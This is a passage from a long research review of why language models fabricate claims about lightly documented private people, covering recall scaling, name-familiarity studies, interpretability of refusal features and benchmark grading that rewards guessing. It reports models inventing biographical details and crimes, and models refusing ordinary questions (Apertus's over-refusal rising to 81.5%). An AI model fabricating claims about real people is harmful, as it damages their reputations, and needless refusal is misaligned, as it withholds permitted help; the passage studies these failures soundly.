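A tenfold increase in works or weights raises quality most at the midpoint of the curve, where quality is 0.5. If the curve stayed as steep as it is there, ten times as many works would add about 0.115 (β/4) and ten times as many weights about 0.37 (α/4). The researchers also fitted straight lines over the whole range, and these have lower slopes because the range includes the flat parts of the curve. On those lines, a topic with 10,000 works scores about 0.08 higher than one with 1,000, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights scores about 0.22 higher than one with 7 billion.

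Increasing model size therefore helps more than increasing coverage by the same factor. Under the fitted formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on a topic. But larger models do not necessarily narrow the gap between common and rare subjects. In the table, the gap between climate change and rural school dropout is almost 0.5 for the largest model but only about 0.2 for the smallest, because the smallest model does badly on everything.

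The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. It did well on nearly all 24 topics, so its quality had almost no correlation with coverage, and it seems to be weak mainly on the rarest topics. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

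The researchers explain the curve with superposition, the idea that a network has to store more facts than it has dimensions, so the patterns for different facts overlap and interfere with one another. In their simplified account, the interference is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts, and the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. More training text strengthens the signal, and a larger model weakens the interference. The researchers chose the S-curve because it conveniently keeps scores between 0 and 1, but it does not follow strictly from this account. A straight line fits the data almost as well, explaining 57% of the variation compared with 60% for the curve.

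The remaining 40% includes some large differences between models. At 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 averaged 0.05 with its reasoning mode off. A formula based only on size and coverage could not predict that gap. The lead author also has a conflict of interest, having co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four authors ran the comparison with human judges. In 301 ratings, the service never accepted an invented reference but failed to confirm 17 real ones. If its misses were mostly obscure works, the scores for rare topics are somewhat too low.

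### Why references are an imperfect guide to people

Nobody has fitted this formula to questions about people, and the number of works on a topic is a poor stand-in for the amount of text about a person. When a topic has more works, a model has more text to learn from but also more correct answers to choose from, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. A model asked to list ten works on energy can choose from millions, while ten works on rural school dropout are almost a third of all those OpenAlex lists on the topic. More newspaper articles about the clerk in the housing office would mostly repeat the same few facts, so β could be quite different for her.

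Another of their results is closer to the case of a person, because other texts mention an individual paper, like an individual person, more or less often. They looked up how often other works had cited each reference that a model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion, so the smaller model recalled mainly the most cited papers. The figures leave out papers that the researchers couldn't find in OpenAlex, which tend to be obscure.

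The smallest models mostly filled in a pattern. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights gave nine references on political science, and eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. A weak model can therefore combine common names with the usual format to produce a complete and plausible reference without recalling any particular work.

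The instructions also left the models little room to admit ignorance, telling them to provide only the list, without commentary, questions or explanations. The researchers recorded only one refusal, by GPT-5 Nano, in 912 combinations of model and topic. The scores therefore measure how good a model's answers are when it has practically no choice but to answer. The clerk's neighbour wouldn't give a chatbot such an instruction, so it might tell him that it knows nothing about her.

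### Do models know less about obscure people?

Li's test of computer scientists suggests that models make more errors about people who appear rarely in their training data, since models did far better on the most cited scientists than on the least cited. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) compared well-known and lesser-known people more directly. The WikiMem test used 100 people of each kind from Wikidata, ranked by the page views, length and number of language versions of their Wikipedia articles. It covered 15 models and five facts about each person: occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship.

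WikiMem gives the model complete sentences rather than questions. For example, it uses a sentence stating that Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris, along with versions that name other birthplaces, and measures how probable each version is under the model. It does this with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the sum of −log p over every token, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A low NLL means that the model gave the sentence a high probability.

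Some values are probable simply because of how a name looks. A Portuguese name makes Portuguese citizenship likely whether or not the model knows anything about the person. To correct for this, Staufer also tested scrambled versions of each name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The published formula includes a generic subject ("This person") as well, but with the weighting that Staufer used those terms cancel out, which leaves

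score = average NLL with the scrambled names − NLL with the real name.

A high score means the real name makes the value more probable than similar-looking names do. The model passes if a true value gets a higher score than 100 false ones. Under the strict count, it has to pass in all eleven wordings of the sentence.

All the models did better on the well-known group. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, passed on 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Mistral-7B passed on 29.0% and 13.5%, respectively. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, did not pass on any of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, compared with 13 of the well-known people.

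The absolute percentages depend on how strictly successes are counted. If one successful wording is enough, the Llama model with 8 billion weights gets credit for over 80% of the facts about well-known people. Size also helped less than in the study of references. The 70-billion-weight Llama scored 18.7% on lesser-known people, slightly below the 8-billion version.

These percentages are not error rates for a chatbot. A model fails the test if it ranks the true birthplace third among 101, but it might still decline to answer when a user asks where the person was born. And a model that picks the right birthplace from a list may not produce it without the list. Everyone in the lesser-known group also has a Wikidata entry, so they are better documented than the clerk.

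### What GPT-4o guessed about ordinary people

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) studied people whom such databases usually leave out. They recruited 303 EU residents through an online research platform. Each person entered a full name, chose three of 50 kinds of personal fact and gave the true answers. GPT-4o then guessed the answers, and the participants judged whether the guesses were right. The top guess was correct 45% of the time.

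That figure is surprisingly high for private people, and the method partly explains it, because GPT-4o can hardly decline to answer and some of the prompts contain a hint. The software sends GPT-4o an unfinished sentence that ends in two letters, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and tells it to return only the corrected last word. For each fact, it tries five wordings, with 20 random pairs of letters and with the first two letters of the true answer, and combines the results.

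Many of the facts are also easy to guess. This table lists seven, with the share of answers that participants said they had seen or posted online.

| Fact | People who chose it | Available online | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 87% | 94% |
| Native language | 56 | 66% | 77% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 65% | 72% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 87% | 17% |
| Occupation | 30 | 83% | 7% |
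| Date of birth | 44 | 49% | 4% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 0% | 88% |

Eight participants tested how many people GPT-4o would guess they had killed, and seven marked its top guess as right. This is not evidence that the model has information about them, because "0" is correct for nearly everyone and models often give that answer. When Staufer and Morehouse tested several models on famous people, the answer was "0" about 80% of the time. The eighth participant marked the guess as wrong. For someone who has killed nobody, any number other than zero would be a grave accusation, though making a model complete a sentence fragment gives only weak evidence of what a chatbot would write in a conversation.

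GPT-4o's accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. The two groups contain different kinds of fact, so the gap isn't direct evidence that GPT-4o learned facts about ordinary people from the web. Gender, for example, is usually visible online but is also easy to guess from a first name. Recalculating from the published table without the gender question reduces the gap from 29 percentage points to about 20. Occupation and academic degree were even more likely than language or hair colour to be online, yet GPT-4o mostly got them wrong. This may be partly because the method tends to cut answers of several words down to one.

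Whether a name was rare made little difference. GPT-4o guessed correctly 50.0% of the time for people who described their name as common and 45.6% for those who described it as rare. But the rarity of a name is a poor measure of how much text is about a particular person. Most text containing a common name is about other people who share it, so a private person with a common name may have no more text about them than one with a rare name. The difference was larger between people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background (50.3%) and those who thought it did not (28.4%), as one would expect if GPT-4o inferred many answers from the name.

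Dates of birth are a better test, because nobody can work out a full date from a name. GPT-4o's answers were right at least 83% of the time for 100 famous people. For the ordinary participants, two guesses out of 44 or 45 were right. The method was nearly the same for both groups, so the difference is strong evidence that GPT-4o recalls far less about private people. But the comparison covers only the two extremes, so it can't show how much text about a person it takes for a model to start recalling their date of birth.

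Criminal convictions, the kind of claim that Holmen and Bernklau faced, were among the 50 options that participants could test. Only three people chose them, too few to learn anything about false convictions. In a separate survey of 155 people, convictions had been among the facts that respondents would worry most about a model generating.

### One researcher, checked by himself

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested models with a request that a curious stranger might make. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he typed "biography of Martin Monperrus" into one model after another and counted the false statements himself (Monperrus, 2026, *MonperrusBench*). He knows of nobody else with his name, which rules out the possibility that the models confused him with a namesake.

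The ranking lists 33 models, although the abstract mentions 29. Thirteen made no false statements, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other 20 made between one and at least ten. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors, but GPT-5.1, released between them, made two, and Gemini 3 Pro made four. Each model gave only one answer, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

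The false statements were specific and sounded plausible for an academic. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Others invented research posts, thesis topics and prizes, or an interest in photography. One credited him with a program that his former students had written. None of the errors he lists involves a crime, and some are flattering.

Declining to answer can also keep the error count low. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised person of that name, and Monperrus treated this as a different kind of failure. GPT-5-nano, one of the 13 models without errors, gave the shortest answer, an eighth as long as the longest. The error count doesn't distinguish models that had more knowledge of him from models that made fewer claims.

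Monperrus describes himself as not widely known and his case as typical of questions about average people. He is little known compared with a celebrity, but many web pages describe his academic career and published software, while the clerk appears in only two newspaper articles. Monperrus's results show that models can write an accurate biography of a moderately documented person, though many still invented details. They can't show whether the same models would do worse on the clerk.

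### Less knowledge does not always mean more false claims

It is tempting to reason that if a model gets 80% of its answers right about one group and 20% right about another, it must spread four times as many falsehoods about the second. But the number of falsehoods also depends on how often the model answers and how much it writes:

false claims per question = share of questions answered × claims per answer × share of claims that are false.

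Zhao and colleagues published all three quantities for most of their models, which allows a rough calculation. It overstates the totals because it counts every unsupported claim as false, and it covers all names, not just people's names.

| Model | Questions answered | Claims per answer | Claims supported | Unsupported claims per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 27.1 | 93.4% | 1.3 |
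| GPT-4o | 95% | 26.7 | 92.3% | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 21.8 | 88.8% | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 30.1 | 75.1% | 7.4 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o differ by only about one percentage point in the share of supported claims, but GPT-4o made about 50% more unsupported claims per question, mainly because Claude 3 Haiku more often declined to write about the harder names. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o was more accurate, with 95.1% of claims supported against 93.7% for Claude 3 Haiku.

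The number of false claims a model makes per question about a lightly documented person depends on the same three quantities: how often it answers, how many claims each answer contains, and what share of those claims are false. Suppose a model always answers questions about a senator, making 25 claims per answer, of which 2% are false. That averages 0.5 false claims per question. It answers a third of the questions about people like the clerk, making 15 claims per answer, of which 20% are false, for an average of 1.0. It answers one in twenty questions about people it has never encountered, making ten claims per answer, of which 90% are false, for an average of 0.45. In this invented example, accuracy falls steadily as people become more obscure, but the middle group has the most false claims per question. If the model instead declined nine out of ten questions about that group, its average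 would fall to 0.3, lower than the senator's.

Whether real models behave like either version depends on how reliably they decline to answer when they lack the facts. The models in these studies differed greatly in this ability, and companies have since replaced many of them. A frequency effect measured on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 may be smaller in a current model that recalls more facts or declines to answer more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results suggest that the effect would then remain mainly for people who rarely appear in the training data, such as the clerk.

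### How many of the false claims are damaging?

How often a model makes damaging false claims about a person depends on how often its claims about her are false and on what share of those false claims would damage her. That share may differ from person to person. It could be higher for a lightly documented person if the few texts about her concern a crime, and lower if a model fills the gaps with ordinary jobs and degrees, as it did for Monperrus. None of the studies above measures this share.

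For *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme searched noyb's complaints, three AI incident databases, and the legal and technical literature for false statements by models about real people, and found very few documented cases. Several widely cited surveys of privacy research did not mention the accuracy of personal data because they concentrated on models that leak true information. Magnussen and Böhme call for dedicated tests and propose eight categories of error. Role errors, for which they give Hood and Bernklau as examples, are a separate category from invented facts and from confusion between people with similar names.

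A test of damaging claims would have to be much larger than most of the studies of people so far. Suppose that false accusations appear in one in 1,000 answers about well-known people and two in 1,000 answers about lightly documented people. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 23,500 independent answers about each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At these rates, a study with one answer about each of 200 or 300 people would most likely find no false accusations at all.

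A large test would also need many different people, because repeating a question about one person does not produce independent answers. They would have to range from senators to people with a handful of articles about them, and the researchers would have to confirm the facts about each person without relying on Wikipedia. The test would need ordinary questions that leave the model free to decline, so that the researchers could measure how often it does. Someone would then have to read the false claims and record which ones accuse the person of something, and whether each accusation is invented, concerns someone else with the same name, or reverses the person's part in a real event.

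## Why do models answer when they know too little about a person?

A model that lacks a fact about someone can guess or decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes wrong guesses likely and that later training rewards them.

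### Why pretraining leads to wrong guesses

The argument about pretraining is a mathematical proof. It starts with the task of telling true statements from false ones, which seems easier than writing. In the test, half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. A language model gives every statement a probability, which can be used to classify it. A statement counts as true if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements.

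Any false statement that passes has a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes write it. True statements that fail the test also lead to errors. A *calibrated* model gives all the statements below the threshold, taken together, as much probability as their share of real text. Since there are far more false statements than true ones, the true ones below the threshold can account for only a little of that probability, and the rest goes to falsehoods. Adding up both effects gives

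error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test that the model gets wrong) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of true statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at this threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little probability overall, rescaling it would improve the model's predictions.

Birthdays are a hard case for this test, because each has 364 wrong alternatives and no pattern shows which date is right. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, a model can only guess it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notes belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text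 are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions will be about people whose birthday the text never gives.

The resulting theorem is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, N is the number of statements, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. For s = 0.20, N = 100 million, E = 364 and δ = 0, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model gets at least 18% of the questions wrong. With 1 million statements, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%.

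The errors in the theorem concern birthdays that are missing from the training text. A model that memorised every birthday it had seen and guessed the others would come close to the minimum error rate. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model must get a fact wrong because it saw it only once, or get the clerk's story wrong because only two articles tell it. In practice, models also fail to retain facts that they saw several times, as Wei and colleagues found with their made-up biographies, and those errors add to the ones in the theorem.

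The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that people ask about each subject as often as the text mentions it, and that each answer is random. The last assumption fits dates of birth but not gender or native language, which GPT-4o could often guess from a name. For a question with only one wrong answer, such as whether the clerk reported the fraud or committed it, the term 2/E equals 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

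### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

A chatbot doesn't have to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. It would be a badly calibrated model of text, but later training doesn't have to preserve calibration. They blame the remaining guesses on how developers score their models.

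Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still rank below an answer that is partly made up.

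They propose that each question should state how confident the model has to be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. This table shows the expected scores without a penalty and with thresholds of 75% and 90%. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

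| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | 75% threshold (wrong answer costs 3) | 90% threshold (wrong answer costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Reply is "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing a random birthday earns a slightly higher expected score than admitting to not knowing. With a 90% confidence threshold, a model should decline to answer even when it has an 80% chance of being right.

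### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

To reply "I don't know" at the right times, a model needs some internal sign of what it can recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many patterns, called *features*, only a few of which are active at any moment. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

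Some features in the middle layers responded almost only to known names, and others almost only to unknown ones. One was active on "LeBron James". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest Gemma 2 chat model, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. When they blocked that feature throughout the network, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, although it reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1.

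In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller pathway in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Without chat formatting, the model continued with "pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and said it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default in every chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the refusal.

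The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Activating the known-answer features during the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them during the question about Jordan sometimes produced words expressing uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

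### Do models really use these features?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the Gemma experiments and confirmed the basic results. The features still separated known from unknown names, and strong steering with the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li instead set the feature to a value near the top of its normal range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

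They also paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown names. Gemma declined the unknown-name questions 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown name to its known partner reproduced 12% of that gap, and copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither result was clearly different from zero.

Another test suggests that the information is there but lies mostly outside these two features. Gemma answered questions more accurately when they used a thing's common name, such as the game title "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare abbreviation, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the internal activity at the end of the name from the common version to the rare one recovered nearly all of the difference in accuracy, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it.

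*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a pattern of activity that identified made-up names perfectly but pushed the model's output towards fabrication instead of refusal. There is good evidence that models register whether a name is familiar, but it is much less clear how they turn that into a refusal. Steering a feature far beyond its normal range is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in an ordinary chat.

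### Is a half-familiar name riskier than an unknown one?

If familiarity can suppress a refusal, a model may answer because it recognises a name, even though it lacks the fact the user wants. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that other people wrote. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for known people and answers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him as well.

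This suggests that a partly known person may be at greater risk than an unknown one, because a model would recognise the name often enough to answer but still lack many of the facts. Ferrando and colleagues could not test this because they discarded the names for which the model's results fell between known and unknown.

Other tests also show that a model's recognition of a subject doesn't always match its knowledge. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, extended Li's earlier work on scientists to 4,685 people, tools, companies and other subjects. They found that models' reports of whether they know a subject follow how prominent it is in text generally, rather than what the particular model can recall. The prediction depends on this kind of mismatch, but the finding doesn't show where false answers are most common.

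In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) compared invented subjects with rare ones. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never appeared in the training corpus Dolma. They also collected real terms and names that appeared there at most 15 times, a range that would include someone covered in two newspaper articles. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place.

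Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of subject, how often models declined to answer about rare subjects correlated at 0.78 with how often they declined for invented ones. The correlation between common and invented subjects was 0.31. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented subjects can stand in for rare ones in tests. But two rates can rise and fall together while one stays well above the other, and the paper doesn't give the rates for rare subjects. The correlation alone can't show whether models fabricate more about rare subjects or about invented ones.

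Models fabricated somewhat more about invented subjects that closely resembled real ones. This fits the idea that models are more likely to answer when a subject looks familiar, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Jung and Gonen also removed people's names for privacy reasons, so their results concern subjects such as medical terms, festivals and elections.

The most direct test of whether partly recognizing a person makes a model answer more readily gives a mixed result. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Google's Gemma-4-12B, in Polish, who various athletes were. It declined to answer for 24% of 42 well-known athletes, 81% of 42 obscure real ones and 64% of 42 invented ones. If partial recognition had this effect, the model should have declined less often for the obscure athletes than for the invented ones, but it declined more often.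 This difference could still be chance, and some of the obscure athletes may have been as unfamiliar to the model as the invented ones.

The well-known athletes may be the half-familiar group for Gemma-4-12B. In a second test, Brzezinka divided Polish people and cities into ten groups by the page views of their Polish Wikipedia articles. When the model did answer, it was right about 25% of the time for the most viewed group and never for the least viewed. If the 25% also applied to the well-known athletes, the rough number of false answers per 100 questions would be as follows.

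| Athletes | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known in Poland | 76% | 75% (assumed) | 57 |
| Obscure | 19% | at most 100% | at most 19 |
| Invented | 36% | 100% | 36 |

On these figures, the model would produce the most falsehoods about people it recognised but knew little about, as the hypothesis predicts. The 57 could be far off, because the accuracy figure used to calculate it comes from a different set of names, which included cities. If the hypothesis is right, the people most at risk of false claims from a general-purpose model of this size may be minor celebrities outside the English-speaking world, rather than people like the clerk.

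This pattern requires a model that sometimes declines to answer. Brzezinka also collected 1,600 answers each from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and two Polish-language models, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B, and found no refusals. Without refusals, better-known people can only gain from the model's extra knowledge about them, and obscure people fare worst. Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least viewed tenth to 68% for the most viewed. Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time even for the most viewed tenth.

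### How often do models decline?

Li and Shi tested 36 models, including leading ones, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the subject. Only about one model in eight recognised a typical gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the usual reply was "unknown". Models that did not recognise a subject either refused or made something up, but the recognition score counts both as failures, so it doesn't measure how often each happened. The clerk's neighbour wouldn't tell a chatbot that "unknown" is an acceptable reply, so models may have refused more often in this test than they do in ordinary use.

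The questions in Jung and Gonen's benchmark are closer to his. This table shows how often five models answered as if an invented event, place or creative work were real.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What is it?" | "When?" | "Where?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
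| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

All five models fabricated more when asked what an invented name referred to than when asked whether the thing existed. Questions that assume a person exists, such as "Who is she?", may therefore lead to more fabrication than questions that leave it open. Newer or larger models sometimes did worse than older or smaller ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama fabricated more often than the 8-billion-weight version on every question about the invented names.

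Models that decline to answer also withhold some answers that would have been correct. The three models that declined most often for invented subjects, Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models, also tended to decline more often for common ones, so part of their good result may come from general caution. Brzezinka's figures allow a rough estimate of the lost answers for Gemma-4-12B, which declined 24 of every 100 questions about well-known athletes. At 25% accuracy, answering them would have added six right answers and 18 wrong ones. The true loss is probably below six right answers, because the well-known athletes it declined to describe were mostly those whose names looked less familiar in its internal activity.

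A model may refuse a question about a person because it doesn't know the answer or because it is cautious about people in general. Gemma-4-12B declined between 52% and 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians but only 3% of those about cities. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that much of a model's internal activity is the same whether it refuses for lack of knowledge or for safety, and that it differs sharply only in the last layers. Counting refusals therefore can't show how well a model detects the limits of its knowledge.

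A refusal also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is true. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that had declined to describe an invented subject, and 17% contained a false claim about something related. One model correctly answered that it had no information about a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a grounded Delta flight, which the researchers marked as a hallucination. A chatbot could decline to describe the clerk and still add a false account of the fraud at her office.

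### Objections to blaming the grading

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, and they show that such grading is common. They don't test whether changing the grading makes a model guess less. The rate of fabrication across Jung and Gonen's whole benchmark ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. Both models are fairly small and developers face much the same benchmarks, so those shared benchmarks can't explain a difference that large.

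A defender of the incentive account can reply that grading pressures models to guess, and that developers resist this pressure to different degrees. Some have trained their models to decline. According to Ferrando and colleagues, for example, Google reported that examples encouraging refusals improved Gemma 2's results on measures of factual accuracy. Such gains need not last into the next generation. On the "What is it?" questions about invented names, Gemma 2 9B fabricated 20% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 86%. Stronger pressure to answer could explain the increase, but so could many other changes between the two models.

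Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many existing benchmarks that penalise admitting ignorance. They add that even when a model can search the web, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess if the search finds nothing useful.

Some errors don't come from missing knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates confabulations, which a model produces however the question is asked, from "semantic illusions", in which it answers wrongly even though it can answer the same or an equivalent question correctly. Kalai and colleagues' framework allows for errors by models that handle a task poorly, such as miscounting the letters in a word. But a rule about declining when ignorant would not stop a model that can name the convicted manager in reply to one question from accusing the clerk in reply to another.

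Like FActScore, the proposed grading counts a wrong birthday and an invented prison sentence equally. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. With a 90% confidence threshold, a model could still be wrong in one of every ten answers it gave at exactly 90% confidence, and the same threshold would apply to accusations and dates of birth.

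## Why do invented biographies sometimes contain crimes?

Lack of knowledge can explain why a model makes something up about a person, but not why it makes up a crime instead of a job or a prize. The accusation might come from the question, the kinds of text in which private people appear, better-known facts about similar people and places, or stereotypes attached to names. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against one another, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on other topics.

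### Questions that already contain the accusation

A question such as "Why did the housing office sue her?" implies that she was sued. If she wasn't, the model can correct the mistake or answer as though she was. Likewise, Volokh asked for law professors who had harassed someone, so anyone the model listed, including Turley, would be accused of harassment.

Experiments in other fields suggest that such wording matters. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed with false health claims more often when the question assumed them more strongly. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests. They hallucinated least, at rates of 43% and 44%, when the request read like a question from a learner or a casual user, and more often when it sounded as if someone had already approved it.

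*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to the clerk's situation. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions, the developers checked by hand what happens when a user looks up a real private person. In one scenario, they used a two-stage prompt to try to make the model invent details of a lawsuit that never happened. In the other, the risk was that the model could write a biography with enough correct information to identify the person but false claims about their life. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, choosing Serbian, in Cyrillic script, as a "low-resource" language, meaning one with relatively little text for training.

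The models almost always rejected the nonexistent lawsuit, except in Serbian. The results for biographies varied widely with the language and the name. Most responses were refusals, and the rest either carried disclaimers or didn't fit a real person closely enough to identify them. Xu and colleagues considered these results better than those of other common open-weight models and went ahead with the release. They don't give the number of people or questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate. They also don't report whether any of the false biographies contained a crime.

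The weakness in Serbian seems to extend beyond accusations. In a separate test, questions assumed that harmful health advice was sound, and the models again corrected them in every language except Serbian. The clerk might therefore be at greater risk if her neighbour asked a loaded question in a language with little training text.

General caution may explain part of the good result in the other languages. The developers also ran a benchmark of unnecessary refusals, on which the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first round of chat training to 81.5% in the released version, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of the benchmark's questions deserve a refusal, so only the trend is informative. Still, models that refuse this readily may turn down a question about a lawsuit without detecting that the lawsuit is fictional. The developers had also filtered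 personal information out of the training text, which other companies may not do to the same extent.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that models get worse at answering questions in general when they check a question's assumptions poorly. For example, a model that rejected true assumptions could deny that the clerk's manager had ever faced trial.

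Loaded questions can't explain every case. Holmen asked ChatGPT only who he was, and none of his known earlier questions were about a crime.

### How private people get into the news

A model that has no facts about a person can still continue the text with whatever usually follows an unfamiliar name and a town. If private people appear in print mostly because of crimes and accidents, the continuation might often be a crime report.

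An early example shows that models learn this format. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, includes a sample in which the model continued a text about a criminal by writing that a "Mr Bateau" had pleaded guilty in February 2012 to breaking into a home in Halifax. The name, place, date and plea are what a local newspaper would print. A model that has started a crime report is likely to add a plea or a sentence. But the prompt had already introduced a criminal. Supporting the explanation would require an example in which a model invents a crime when given a name and a town but no mention of a criminal.

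Data on news coverage only partly support the idea. In *Deciding What's News*, the sociologist Herbert Gans analysed American national news from 1967, 1971 and 1975. Ordinary people took up 10% to 23% of the domestic coverage. The table shows how much of that coverage went to three groups, and the last row gives a comparison for well-known people. "Offenders" includes people who were only accused and people who broke social rules rather than laws.

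| Share of coverage | CBS News, 1967 | Newsweek, 1967 | Newsweek, 1971 | Newsweek, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
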